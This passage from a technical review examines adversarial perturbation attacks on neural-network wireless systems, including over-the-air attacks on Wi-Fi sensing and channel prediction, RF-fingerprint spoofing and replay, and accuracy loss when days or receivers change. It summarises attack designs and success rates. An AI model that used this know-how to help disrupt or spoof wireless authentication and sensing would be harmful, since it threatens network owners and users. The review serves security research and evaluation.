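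The search method in the first version may explain this. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes built the perturbation in many small steps and smoothed it again after each one. Repeated smoothing blurs the perturbation further, so every step may have undone some of the progress of earlier ones. The first version also penalised perturbed recordings that differed statistically from clean ones. This condition concerns avoiding detection and has little to do with how radio waves travel. These two choices could have made the search miss perturbations that obey the limits and would have worked.

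The problem is clearer in the universal perturbations of the first version. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes reported that "realism" reduced the average success of these perturbations from 48.3% to 0.8%, but "realism" combined two changes. One kept the natural correlations of the channel. The other averaged the updates over batches of recordings during computation, which does not make a perturbation any more feasible for a radio. With the correlations alone, average success was 22.4%, close to the 20.5% and 30.3% in the revision.

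In the revision, attack success on one dataset rose from 2.2% without the limits to 5.4% with them. A complete search without limits would have found everything that the limited search found, so either the unlimited search was incomplete or the difference is noise.

Noise is quite plausible. The first version's test sets held between 264 and 996 recordings, so 3.2 percentage points is only 8 to 32 recordings. Results also varied by about this much between set-ups. With the weakest perturbations, white-box success on person identification averaged 2.5% with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. An incomplete search would have wider consequences, because if the search without limits missed successful attacks on one dataset, it may have missed them on others, and the real gap between the two kinds of test would then be larger than the table shows. If the limited search was the weaker one on the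 activity datasets, as the changes between versions suggest, the real gap would be smaller.

It is therefore plausible that tests without physical limits overstate the danger from radio attacks, but this has not been measured. The revised figures also do not show that the limits make these classifiers safe, because attacks under the limits still succeeded on between a fifth and a third of the activity recordings.

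*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) adds its perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas and leaves out the attacker's own channel, which would restrict the directions in which an attacker could perturb the signal. It presents the results as a vulnerability of the receiver's model, not as an attack that someone could carry out over the air. This narrower claim is easier to defend, and the Wi-Fi sensing figures, with or without limits on the perturbations, support the same kind of claim about the five networks.

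## Attacks transmitted with real radio hardware

Transmitting a perturbation with real radio hardware exposes it to every obstacle at once, including those that channel models leave out. Few researchers have done this, and most of the networks they attacked do not classify radio signals.

### What transmission adds

Two independent radios generate their carrier waves with separate oscillators, whose frequencies always differ slightly. At 5 GHz, a difference of one part in a million is 5,000 cycles per second, so the attacker's signal makes a full turn relative to the legitimate one every 0.2 milliseconds. A real attacker therefore cannot know the phase angle at which the perturbation will meet the signal, unlike Kim and colleagues' simulated attackers.

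A timing error also rotates the perturbation's phase by an amount that depends on frequency. In a Wi-Fi channel 20 MHz wide, a delay of 50 nanoseconds, the time a radio wave takes to travel 15 metres, rotates the phase at one edge of the channel by a full circle relative to the other edge.

The attacker does not know the input either, because it depends on *H*ₜ, which the attacker cannot measure from a different location. The perturbation therefore has to be universal. Any estimate of *H*ₐ is slightly out of date and includes the imperfections of both radios' electronics. The receiver then processes the combined signal before passing it to the network. For example, it may correct the legitimate device's frequency error or convert its measurements into a map of likely positions.

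A transmitted attack is also more constrained than a digital one when the receiver has several antennas. In a digital test on a 16-antenna receiver, the experimenter can change each antenna's reading separately. A transmitter with one antenna chooses only one value per frequency, and the physical channel determines how that value appears at all 16 antennas, so the attacker controls a sixteenth as many values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, give this as the reason their attack needed more power against a 16-antenna system than against a four-antenna one.

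### Predicting a channel and a position

Liu and colleagues described their attack as the first on machine-learning-based wireless systems to use real hardware. Later attacks have done more damage, but the design is still instructive. The attacker has one antenna, does not coordinate with the legitimate devices and does not know where they are. The attacker knows the type of network and the receiver's processing steps, and can collect data similar to the network's training data. In the white-box tests, the attacker also has the network itself.

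Liu and colleagues carried out an over-the-air attack on FIRE, a neural network that helps a base station aim its signals at a phone. The station needs to know the channel from each of its antennas to the phone. FIRE predicts that channel from the phone's transmissions on another frequency, so the phone does not have to report it. Liu and colleagues rebuilt FIRE and trained it on measurements from their laboratory. They scored its predictions by SNR, here the ratio of the true channel's energy to the energy of the prediction error.

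The median SNR of 17.8 dB fell by 4.1 dB under attack and by 2.1 dB under Gaussian noise. (A ratio elsewhere in the paper implies a 1.9 dB drop under noise.) The error therefore grew from about 1.7% of the channel's energy to about 4.3% under attack and about 2.7% under noise. From the SNRs, Liu and colleagues calculated that the attack would cut the data rate by 27% and noise would cut it by 13%. The perturbation's average power was 4.7% of the client's signal power at the base station, a PSR of about −13 dB.

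Any interference would thus have done about half of the damage, measured in decibels. The other half may overstate how much the attack's design helped, because Liu and colleagues gave the attack and the noise the same limit on their largest value at any frequency, not the same total power. An optimized perturbation can stay close to that limit at most frequencies, while random noise is usually well below it, so the attack may have had more power. They report the power of their perturbations but not of the noise.

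Their other, more informative control was a universal perturbation computed without any allowance for radio conditions. When transmitted, it did no better than noise, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' simulations. Removing only the knowledge of *H*ₐ reduced the attack's effect by 59.5%. Removing only the allowance for poor synchronization reduced it by just 7.5%, perhaps because FIRE's own processing corrects some timing and frequency errors.

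The attack needed a fresh estimate of *H*ₐ, and each perturbation took 13 seconds on average to compute. This was workable because the attacker and the base station were both stationary. At 5 GHz, if either had moved about three centimetres during that time, the perturbation would have been out of date before the attacker sent it.

The second target, DLoc, estimates a device's position from signals at four routers. Training it in a new place requires a mapping robot, which Liu and colleagues did not have, so they simulated this attack on channels that DLoc's developers had recorded. The attack increased the median error of 1.04 metres by 71 cm. The paper's introduction lists the increase from Gaussian noise as 2 cm, but its results section lists it as 8 cm and attributes the 2 cm to the simple universal perturbation. The attack clearly increased the error more than noise did in either case,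 but its power was about half the signal's, which is hard to call small.

Both networks predict quantities, so these results are only indirect evidence about classifiers. The error in a predicted quantity grows steadily as the input changes, whereas a classifier's answer changes only when the input crosses the boundary between two categories. The same disturbance could therefore leave one classifier's accuracy unchanged and ruin another's.

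### Transmitted attacks that end at a classifier

Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, also believed they were the first to report results from a radio testbed. They attacked a classifier that identified which of five software-defined radios (radios that generate and process their signals in software) was transmitting. The radios were all the same model and sent the same Wi-Fi signal, and the classifier was right 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Impostor radios passed for the devices they imitated 20% of the time with their own signals, 30% when they replayed recordings, and up to 97% when a neural network had learned to alter their signals.

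The attacker could see the classifier's scores for its attempts, which a radio attacker normally cannot, although Restuccia and colleagues call this a black-box attack. The impostors were also spoofing, so they sent the whole signal themselves and had no legitimate transmission to synchronize with. Restuccia and colleagues added a perturbation to somebody else's signal only in simulation.

In *Magmaw*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023; presented at a security conference in February 2025) transmitted perturbations on top of another device's signal. They attacked a newer type of radio link, in which one neural network turns an image, video, speech recording or sentence directly into radio symbols and another reconstructs it at the receiver. The attacker does not know the networks, the type of data, the modulation or the channel between the legitimate devices, and shares no clock with them. It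 does know the general type of network, the published standards and the statistics of *H*ₐ, its own channel to the victim's receiver. Chang and colleagues obtained those statistics by moving an antenna around and measuring the channel 2,000 times, so this attacker was well informed about the site.

At PSRs between −20 and −10 dB, the attack lowered the quality of received images by up to 8.04 dB, or about six times the squared error. The similarity score between the sent and received text, where 1 is a perfect match, fell as low as 0.338. Chang and colleagues also passed the received data to four classifiers, three that recognised human activities in video and one that labelled events from pictures and sound together. The attack succeeded 81.6% of the time on average, 8.7% less often than a white-box attack, while random noise had very little effect.

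They counted an attack as successful when it changed the answer the classifier gave without an attack, which is a better measure than Ma and colleagues' formula. The result shows that a weak transmitted perturbation can pass through a whole receiver and still change a classifier's decision. Because these classifiers label reconstructed video and sound rather than radio signals, the result does not show how a modulation classifier or a fingerprinting system would respond.

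Chang and colleagues also tested defenses, giving the defender detailed knowledge of how the attack worked. Adversarial training did not stop the attack, and it reduced quality even without one. The defender also tried generating perturbations with a network of the same design as the attacker's and subtracting them from the received signal. This made the results worse because the generated perturbations did not match those the attacker had sent. A detector ranked a perturbed signal above a clean one between 52.5% and 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught about 75% of perturbed signals when the attacker had not prepared for detection.

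One defender canceled the attack completely, but only because it knew the exact perturbation, *H*ₐ and the timing. Without the timing, it reduced the attack's effect on the link by at most 21%. The lack of a shared clock is usually an obstacle for the attacker, but here it made the attack harder to cancel.

### Wi-Fi sensing

Attacks on Wi-Fi sensing come closer to the question, since the classifier's input is a measurement of the channel itself. They fall into two groups according to which transmitter the attacker uses. A receiver estimates the CSI by dividing what it receives at each frequency by the known signal *x*. If a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, the estimate is

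*Ĥ* = *H*ₜ + *H*ₐ*δ*/*x* + *n*/*x*

If the attacker has taken over the legitimate transmitter, it is

*Ĥ* = *H*ₜ(1 + *δ*/*x*) + *n*/*x*

In the second case, *H*ₐ disappears. Changing the transmitted signal by 5% at one frequency changes the CSI there by 5%, wherever the devices are, and there is no second clock to account for. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (2024) uses this approach, altering the preambles of Wi-Fi packets. Chang and colleagues object that it requires malicious firmware on the victim's transmitter and consider a signal from outside more realistic. Loupa and colleagues (2025), in *The micro-Doppler Attack Against AI-based Human Activity Classification from Wireless Signals*, also manipulate the waveform, and reduced a CNN's activity-recognition accuracy to less than 10%.

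An attacker who uses a separate transmitter faces all the obstacles again. The attacker in *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) sends universal perturbations into the room, without knowing which neural network is in use, to try to make a system reject a legitimate user or report a wrong breathing rate. An earlier attack, WiAdv, imitates how a gesture changes the signal. The 2024 work on preambles describes its attack as the first physical attack on deep-learning-based Wi-Fi sensing, but the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes WiAdv as the first to explore physical attacks on Wi-Fi gesture recognition. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes point out that studies in this area differ widely in set-up, network size and assumptions about the attacker, so ranking them by success rate would mean little.

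Other recent studies tested attacks only in software. In *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached success rates of up to 97.0% in white-box and 95.6% in black-box tests, but added the perturbation to the network's input, deliberately choosing this as the worst case. In *Noise, Why Can't You Bend?*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026) include physical delivery in their description of the attacker, but evaluated their detector on existing datasets.

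### How much of the effect survives

Perturbations designed without radio in mind seem to lose most of their advantage when transmitted over the air. Liu and colleagues saw this with a simple universal perturbation, and Chang and colleagues found something similar. On images, the attack by Chang and colleagues did up to 5.68 dB more damage than a universal perturbation that ignored synchronization and the details of the link. An attack that other researchers had demonstrated on simulated data did about as well as random noise, but it was built for a different kind of message, so the mismatch may explain its failure just as well as the transmission does.

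An attack designed to survive transmission, however, remained effective when sent over real radio hardware. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit on the perturbation from 20% to 25% of the channel's average amplitude, their transmitted attack on FIRE lowered the SNR by 7.4 dB. At the same 25% limit, their simulation on recorded channels gave a drop of about 6.2 dB for a white-box attacker. The two tests probably used different recordings, so the larger drop in the transmitted test may not be meaningful. The results are probably close because the simulation already included random timing and phase.

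An attack is weaker when the attacker does not know the input. In a simulation with a 30% perturbation limit, an attacker who knew each input lowered FIRE's SNR by 10.97 dB and increased its prediction error about twelvefold. An attacker with a single universal perturbation lowered the SNR by 7.77 dB and increased the error about sixfold. A digital test that uses a separate perturbation for every input therefore gives the attacker an advantage that a transmitted attack on an unpredictable signal cannot have.

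Fading reduces the effect further. In Restuccia and colleagues' simulations, a perturbation cut a modulation classifier's accuracy from 60% to about 20% without fading and to about 30% with it. None of the three hardware studies reports the most direct test of the gap, which would be to run the same attack on the same radio-signal classifier both digitally and by radio. Comparing Yin and colleagues' 97.0% with Chang and colleagues' 81.6% doesn't measure the gap, because the tasks, networks and perturbation strengths all differ.

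### One site each

| Study | Site | Positions | Victim's equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restuccia and colleagues | one office of about 208 m² | antennas hung from the ceiling | software-defined radios |
| Liu and colleagues, FIRE only | one laboratory, 10 × 7 m | 16 for the client, one each for the attacker and base station | commercial Wi-Fi router and software-defined radio |
| Chang and colleagues | one room, 10 × 8 m | two arrangements of transmitter and receiver, with and without a clear line of sight | software-defined radios |

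Liu and colleagues ran five ten-second rounds with each method at each of 16 client positions, collecting 8,000 channel estimates per position and 128,000 per method. The 1,600 or so estimates from a single round describe nearly the same channel, so the evidence is closer to 80 rounds, or even 16 positions, in a single room. The training data came from the same laboratory, as did the data for the substitute network in their simulated black-box test, where the attack lost only 0.5 dB compared with the white-box attack. A substitute trained on another building's channels might do much worse. Kim and colleagues found such a drop when their simulated attacker trained on signals from a different position.

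Chang and colleagues found the attack almost as effective without a clear line of sight between transmitter and receiver. This suggests that the result does not depend on one favorable setup, but they tested both setups in the same room, where the attacker had measured the channel in advance.

No study in the table attacked a network in commercial service. Liu and colleagues' router was an ordinary product, but they rebuilt FIRE from its published description. Chang and colleagues also built their link from published designs. Liu and colleagues gave their attacker the training data and a description of the receiver's processing, which someone attacking the motion detection in Comcast's routers probably would not have.

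## Measurements of accuracy when the day, place or receiver changes

Unlike the single-site attack experiments, studies of distribution shift deliberately test a classifier on another day, in another position or with another receiver, and count its errors with no attacker present. Most concern RF fingerprinting, which identifies devices by differences so small that ordinary changes elsewhere in the signal can hide them.

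### Why the fingerprint comes mixed with everything else

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, write the received signal (again with simplified symbols) as

*r* = *G*(*H*ₜ*F*ₖ(*x*)) + *n*

Here *F*ₖ is the distortion that transmitter *k*'s hardware adds to the signal *x*, *H*ₜ is the channel as before, and *G* is the distortion that the receiver adds. Only *F*ₖ comes from the transmitter. But the network is trained only on *r* and the label *k*, and it will use anything in *r* that helps predict *k*.

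If each device stays in one position during recording, the channel *H*ₜ differs between devices but is the same for all of one device's packets, so it identifies the device, often more clearly than *F*ₖ does. If one receiver records every device, its effect *G* is the same for all of them and cannot distinguish them. However, the network learns each device's distortion as it appears after *G*, and a new receiver changes that appearance for every device.

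In *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning*, Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow (2020) tested whether a network would learn conditions that change from day to day instead of the device's own characteristics. Their network is now dated, but the experiment isolates the cause well. They began with recordings of 19 commercial Wi-Fi devices without channel distortion, on which the network was 99.6% accurate. To simulate one day, they gave all of a device's packets the same frequency offset, which is the mismatch between the transmitter's and receiver's clocks. Accuracy on the training data was 94.2%. When they drew new offsets to simulate a second day, accuracy fell to 9.7%, compared with 5.3% for guessing. When they gave each device a fixed channel instead of an offset, accuracy was 98% on the same day and 5.8% on another.

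These figures probably overstate the loss between two real days. Clocks drift with temperature and age, but a device's offset on Tuesday is likely to be fairly close to its offset on Monday. Cekic and colleagues instead drew new offsets from the full range that the Wi-Fi standard allows. The experiment still shows that the network had learned very little about the hardware distortions, even though the same design could identify devices almost perfectly when it had no easier cue to use.

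### Successive days

Earlier studies had found that a fingerprinting network lost about 50 percentage points of accuracy when it was trained on one day and tested on another, and had mostly attributed the loss to the channel. In *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023) removed the wireless channel by connecting the radios with a cable. Six software-defined radios of one model took turns transmitting to a seventh. In the first test, they made 13 rounds of five-minute recordings over three days and restarted both radios after every recording. The network's average accuracy on a round it had not trained on was between 30% and 60%, compared with 17% for guessing. In the second test, they recorded each transmitter continuously for three days, and the network was about 99% accurate on stretches it had not trained on.

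AlHazbi and colleagues concluded that restarting the radios is a major cause of the drop. The first test is good evidence that the channel cannot be the whole explanation, because people and furniture don't affect a signal in a cable. The second test is weaker evidence, because each transmitter had its own uninterrupted recording. The network may have recognised something peculiar to that recording, such as the state in which the receiver had started up, instead of the transmitter. Both radios also restarted together, so the experiment cannot show which of them changed.

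Shen and colleagues' measurements suggest that the receiver can cause accuracy to fall from one day to the next. They placed ten LoRa devices one metre from the receiver in a home and trained one network on recordings from a cheap receiver and another on those from an expensive one. Over the next three days, accuracy with the cheap receiver was more than 40 percentage points lower than on the first day, while accuracy with the expensive one hardly changed. Nothing else in the set-up differed, so the cheap receiver had probably drifted.

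Some systems show no consistent loss from day to day. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, used recordings of six Wi-Fi transmitters from four days spread over a month. They trained on the first day and tested on receivers not used in training. With three training receivers, ordinary training reached 68.1% accuracy on the first day and between 71.0% and 72.5% on the other three. The radios had fixed positions in an indoor testbed, and the preprocessing removed an estimate of the channel, so less changed between days than in most deployments. The number of days between training and testing is therefore a poor measure of shift, which depends on whether the clocks, the channel or the state of the radios changed in that time.

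### New receivers and new places

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, changing the receiver reduced accuracy more than waiting a day. A network trained with one cheap receiver was about 90% accurate with that receiver but about 20% accurate with the worst of 19 others, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained with an expensive receiver was equally accurate with a second unit of the same model but much less accurate with most other receiver models.

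In *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 12 Wi-Fi transmitters and three receivers and compared four ways of presenting the signal to the network.

| Input to the network | Training receiver | First new receiver | Second new receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| ratio of spectra, designed to cancel the channel | 96.8% | 69.2% | 57.9% |
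| raw I/Q samples | 95.2% | 55.4% | 42.7% |
| frequency spectrum | 92.8% | 66.6% | 52.5% |
| I/Q samples with the clock offset corrected | 89.8% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

Raw samples ranked second of the four inputs on the training receiver but last on both new receivers, so a comparison on the training receiver alone would have given the wrong ranking for the new ones.

Tests with real hardware also show that a new receiver can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Division-based Receiver-agnostic RFF Identification in WiFi Systems*, connected ten commercial Wi-Fi devices to software-defined receivers by cable. In the worst pairing of training and test receivers, an older method meant to cancel the receiver's distortion reached only 35.3% accuracy. Pan and colleagues found that ordinary training on two receivers gave 59.5% or 64.6% on unseen ones, depending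 on which two were used for training. Each receiver in their testbed is in a different position, so changing the receiver also changes the channel, and the accuracy figures combine both effects.

Moving the transmitters further away lowers accuracy mainly because of noise. Shen and colleagues tested a network trained on recordings made at one metre in an office building with three receivers and six transmitter locations. Each receiver's accuracy was above 85% at the two nearest locations, about 60% at the next two and about 40% at the last two, which were more than 20 metres away. The SNR fell from above 30 dB to about 10 dB over the same distances.

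### Remedies and how much accuracy they recovered

Engineers can reduce the loss of accuracy by varying the misleading feature during training, removing it from the signal, training the network to ignore it, or adapting the system to each new receiver. The tests differ too much to compare the gains.

| Remedy | Test | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clock offsets in training | Cekic and colleagues: new emulated day | 9.7% | 91.5% |
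| Estimating and undoing the clock offset | the same | 9.7% | 96.4% |
| Random channels in training | Cekic and colleagues: new emulated channel | 5.8% | 47.8% |
| Pooling many samples into an image | AlHazbi and colleagues: new recording over the air | about 45% | about 85% |
| Receiver-independent features | Shen and colleagues: worst of 20 receivers | about 20% | above 75% |
| Receiver-independent features | Pan and colleagues: unseen receivers, five in training | 77.2% | 80.8% |
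| Converting the new receiver's samples | He and colleagues: two new simulated receivers | 69.2% and 57.9% | at least 90% |

**Varying the misleading feature.** Augmentation means training on altered copies of the recordings. Cekic and colleagues gave each copy a random clock offset or channel, and usually did best when every device got the same set of alterations, so that none of them could identify a device. They also altered each test packet in 100 ways and added up the network's scores. (The 91.5% in the table is uncertain, because another of their tables gives 87.1% for what appears to be the same set-up.)

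Augmentation worked less well for channels because an added channel multiplies the original one instead of replacing it. If reflections cancel a frequency for device 4, that frequency stays missing in every altered copy, and its absence still identifies device 4. Recordings from more days solve this because the missing frequencies differ from day to day. With augmentation, accuracy rose from 47.8% with one emulated training day to 79.7% with three and 97.7% with ten. When both clock and channel changed, a network without a remedy did no better than guessing, even with 20 emulated training days.

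A receiver can estimate the clock offset from the repeating pattern in the preamble and undo it, which gave higher accuracy than augmentation. Estimating and undoing the channel left accuracy 26.5 points below augmentation even with 20 training days, probably because the remaining errors were larger than the fingerprint. A clock offset is a single number, whereas a channel with several reflections takes many numbers to describe.

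Division, which Ma and colleagues' spectrograms already use against the channel, avoids the estimate. Dividing the spectrum of one known part of a packet by that of another cancels the effects of both the channel and the receiver, leaving the ratio between the transmitter's distortions of the two parts. If the transmitter distorts them almost identically, the ratio is nearly constant and noise dominates. Yang and colleagues explain the older method's 35.3% accuracy this way. By dividing a different pair of parts, they improved accuracy on a new receiver in a crowded office by 2.4 to 38 percentage points over the older method. Their best wireless result was 94.9%. The cancellation requires the receiver to distort both parts in the same way, which a strongly nonlinear receiver may not do.

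In *Robustness and Security Enhancement of Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification in Time-Varying Channels*, Yang, Camtepe and colleagues (2024) divided one of two successive transmissions by the other. The two were sent at different power levels because an amplifier distorts strong signals more. They also retrained the network on a small number of recordings from the place of use. With 20 LoRa devices, accuracy improved by an average of 33.3% indoors and 34.5% outdoors. Retraining on site weakens security because it gives an impostor a chance to supply some of the recordings.

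To make the network ignore differences between receivers, Shen and colleagues train a second classifier to identify the receiver from the features the network extracts, and they adjust those features until the second classifier fails. They call this adversarial training, but it involves no attacker and has little to do with training on adversarial perturbations. Accuracy stayed above 75% on all 20 receivers when the five training receivers were of different models, but it remained poor on several other models when all five were units of one cheap model.

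The comparison in the table combines two changes, however. The network at about 20% was trained on one receiver, while the network above 75% was trained on five and also used the new training method. Pan and colleagues compared methods on equal sets of receivers, and their results suggest that the additional receivers matter more. Their own method, which separates the transmitter's features from the receiver's, was 0.9 to 9.1 points more accurate than ordinary training. Going from two training receivers to five improved ordinary training by 17.7 points, although this also meant two and a half times as many recordings. A standard method with the same kind of second classifier that Shen and colleagues used was less accurate than ordinary training in most of the comparisons.

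**Adapting to the new receiver.** He et al. send signals from one transmitter by cable to both the old and new receivers, and train a small network to convert the new receiver's samples into what the old one would have recorded. This almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but only in simulation, where a few numbers describe each receiver and the calibration had little to correct. Shen et al. retrained their network on 20 labelled packets from each device and gained up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on the worst receivers. *Exploiting Radio Frequency Fingerprints for Device Identification* (2025) addresses the harder case where engineers have only unlabelled signals from the new receiver and no longer have the original training data.

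AlHazbi and colleagues' images, which do not fit neatly under any of these principles, each show how often every combination of I and Q occurs among 100,000 samples, which averages out much of the noise. At their sampling rate, collecting the samples takes a tenth of a second of continuous transmission, far longer than a Wi-Fi packet, so the method would need many packets from a typical device for one decision.

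### What a random split hides

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the recordings and set a random share aside. If the recordings come in sessions, almost every test packet then has close neighbours in the training data, recorded with the same channel, clock offset and equipment state. A network that has learned those conditions will still score well.

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), a study of the transponders that ships use to report their position, found that under a random split, 91% of the test transmissions came within a minute of a training transmission from the same vessel. It therefore treats its random-split result as an upper bound, and also runs tests at least half an hour, about five days and at least ten days after enrolment.

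*Deep Learning-Based Physical Layer Authentication Using 5G NR Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 2.58% for one system when the data were split randomly into training and test sets. The rate was 3.92%, about 50% higher, when the test data came later than the training data. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects legitimate devices as often as it accepts impostors. The study calls the lower figure misleading. The later data came from the same testbed, so a new site or receiver could raise the error rate further.

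Holding out whole recordings is better than shuffling packets, but it may not be enough. In their wireless test, AlHazbi and colleagues made three rounds of recordings on each of four days and tested on a randomly chosen round. When the training set contained all 11 other rounds, two of them always came from the same day as the test round. Accuracy with raw samples also varied widely between trials. Some single trials exceeded 80% although the average was poor, so a study that ran only one such trial could easily have reported success. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026), a benchmark of satellite signals, uses a stricter design. It trains a network on an initial period and then tests it, without updates, on each date from day 8 to day 32, which shows the spread between days as well as the average.

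High accuracy can also depend on the choice of devices. In the tests by Yang, Li and colleagues, most of the ten devices were of different models, and the network often confused two that contained the same Wi-Fi module. High accuracy on such a set may mostly reflect differences between product lines, while authentication requires telling apart two units of the same product. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (2026) investigates this distinction. It also cites recent work arguing that high accuracy does not show why a network succeeds, because the network may rely on artefacts of the receiver or other shortcuts. Pan and colleagues' lower figures, for six transmitters with chips from one family, may therefore be more informative than the 94.9%.

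Synthetic benchmarks have the same problem, but more severely. One program generates both the training and the test data, so the test signals follow the distribution the network has already seen and contain only the effects programmed into them. In *AI for Wireless Waveform Recognition* (May 2026), a survey that concentrates on modulation classification, Zhao, Yang and colleagues found that the common benchmark datasets have significant limitations in channel variety, range of modulations and realism. For example, the fading in RML2016.10a is nearly constant.

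Cekic and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated hardware distortions, and their best combination of remedies reached 91.8% accuracy, against 91.4% with real devices. This agreement supports their model of the hardware but provides no evidence about real days, because both versions used emulated ones. The emulation contains no restarts or receiver drift, which were probably the main causes of failure in the measurements by AlHazbi and by Shen.

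### Average conditions and the worst condition

A test under distribution shift estimates the classifier's expected error rate, which is the sum of *p*(*s*)*e*(*s*) over all conditions *s*, where *p*(*s*) is the probability of condition *s* and *e*(*s*) is the error rate under it. When an attacker can choose the condition, the relevant error rate is instead the largest *e*(*s*) among the conditions the attacker can produce, however rare they are in ordinary use. For example, if a classifier always fails under a channel condition that occurs 0.1% of the time and never fails otherwise, its expected error rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who can create that condition at will can make it fail every time.

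Ma and colleagues' fingerprinting networks stayed accurate on every test day, but one weak universal perturbation, added directly to the input, made the LSTM misclassify most packets.

An attack can reduce accuracy more than a change of receiver does while altering the signal less. In He and colleagues' simulation, the new receivers altered the signal by about 0.8% and 1.6% of its energy, and the best network lost 28 and 39 percentage points of accuracy. Ma and colleagues' per-packet perturbation had 0.1% of the input's power and lowered their CNN's accuracy by 92 points. The devices and input formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the explanation that a change of receiver alters the signal in an arbitrary direction, while an attacker chooses the direction that reduces accuracy most.

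A classifier that resists an attacker can still fail when the day, place or receiver changes. An attack test covers only changes within the attacker's power budget, and a new receiver or a restarted radio can change the signal by more than that, or in a way that no added perturbation resembles. Even within a known range of changes, a classifier trained only on the extremes can be inaccurate between them. Cekic and colleagues trained a network on only the two largest clock offsets in their test range, one in each direction. Its accuracy was 99.3% at those offsets, 13.5% on offsets spread evenly between them, and 3.3% with no offset.

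## Experiments in which one device passes for another

The case for authenticating devices by RF fingerprinting is that hardware distortions are hard to forge. An intruder can copy another device's address and data, but not easily the flaws in its oscillator and amplifier. Even a replayed recording should fail, because the replaying radio adds flaws of its own. To keep intruders out, though, the network must also identify devices by their hardware distortions, and the accuracy losses after a change of day or place cast doubt on whether it does. It must also reject signals from unknown devices, which most fingerprinting networks cannot do.

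### An intruder with no inside knowledge

*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports a test with six software-defined radios of the same model in one laboratory. Four acted as legitimate transmitters, one as the access point that decides who may join, and one as the intruder, about two metres from the access point. No transmitter had a direct path to a receiver. The intruder could record the legitimate devices' signals and transmit its own, but it knew nothing about the classifier and could not tamper with its training. The classifier was a typical CNN that takes raw I/Q samples and picks one of the four devices.

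In the first experiment, the legitimate devices sent frames with random contents, and the CNN reached 99.95% accuracy in training. When tested on signals recorded later and in another place, it classified 98.71% of device 4's signals as device 3's. The researchers considered this consistent error a security problem because the CNN might just as consistently classify an outsider's signals as those of one legitimate device.

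They then tested replay, in which the intruder sends recordings of the legitimate devices, and reported a success rate of 95.96%. In the earlier hardware test by Restuccia and colleagues, replayed recordings passed for the imitated device only 30% of the time.

The 95.96% is hard to interpret. The study lists the intruder's recordings, but no recordings by the access point of the replayed signals. If the researchers fed the intruder's recordings straight to the CNN, the intruder's transmitter never added the flaws that should reveal a replay. They also call the attack untargeted, so passing for any legitimate device counts as success. By that definition, the attack would succeed 100% of the time, because the CNN can only answer with one of the four legitimate devices. The figure probably measures something narrower, such as the share of recordings that the CNN labeled as the device they came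 from.

In the second experiment, the legitimate devices all repeated one fixed frame, and this time the CNN stayed accurate on later recordings. In a repeat of the replay test, the CNN reportedly classified the intruder's recordings as legitimate devices with high confidence. In a further test, the intruder used its own radio to send either the same fixed frame or random ones, without using recordings of other devices. The CNN labelled these signals as follows.

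| Intruder sends | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the familiar frame | 1.86% | 0% | 0.09% | 98.06% |
| random frames | 13.8% | 0.49% | 48.03% | 37.68% |

The researchers conclude that the CNN had learned the access point's surroundings and the pattern of the frame as well as the hardware. An intruder in the same room who sends the same frame reproduces the surroundings and the pattern without forging the hardware's distortions.

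### Four possible answers

A classifier with four outputs assigns one of them to every input, even a signal from an unknown device or pure noise. The survey *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (2025) explains that such a classifier labels a rogue device as the legitimate device with the closest features. Each row of the table therefore adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, and the intruder passed for some legitimate device every time, whichever frames it sent. These totals don't measure how good the imitation was. The spread of the labels and the results when the system can reject a signal are more informative.

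The 98.06% is far above the 25% that an even spread would give. But the intruder sent the same frame repeatedly from one fixed position, so the CNN received nearly the same input each time and would be expected to give nearly the same answer. Random frames vary the input, which spreads the answers out. Both results could therefore occur even if the CNN had learned nothing about the frame. The experiment lacks a control that repeats a fixed frame absent from the CNN's training data. If the CNN also assigned most of those signals to one device, repetition would explain the result as well as familiarity with the frame does.

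The surroundings are also an incomplete explanation. All four legitimate devices transmitted to the same access point, so any reflections near it affected all of them. Such reflections could make an intruder's signal resemble the training data, but they do not explain why the CNN would label the signal as device 4 rather than device 1. The study is also inconsistent about where the recordings were made. Its text describes training and test recordings from different locations, but its list of recordings gives the same location for both. If the list is right, the CNN may have stayed accurate partly because the location had not changed.

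Other work better supports the broader conclusion that these networks learn more than hardware. Cekic and colleagues demonstrated it by changing one condition at a time. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* found strong device-specific information in signals from 122 Wi-Fi radios of one model, but could not separate it from the effects of the recording session because each radio was recorded in only one. The study also compared real hardware families with 999 random groupings of the same devices. In both a Wi-Fi and a LoRa dataset, the real families carried more recognisable signal than every random grouping. This could help an intruder who buys the same model as the victim, although the study could not rule out that devices of one family also shared recording conditions.

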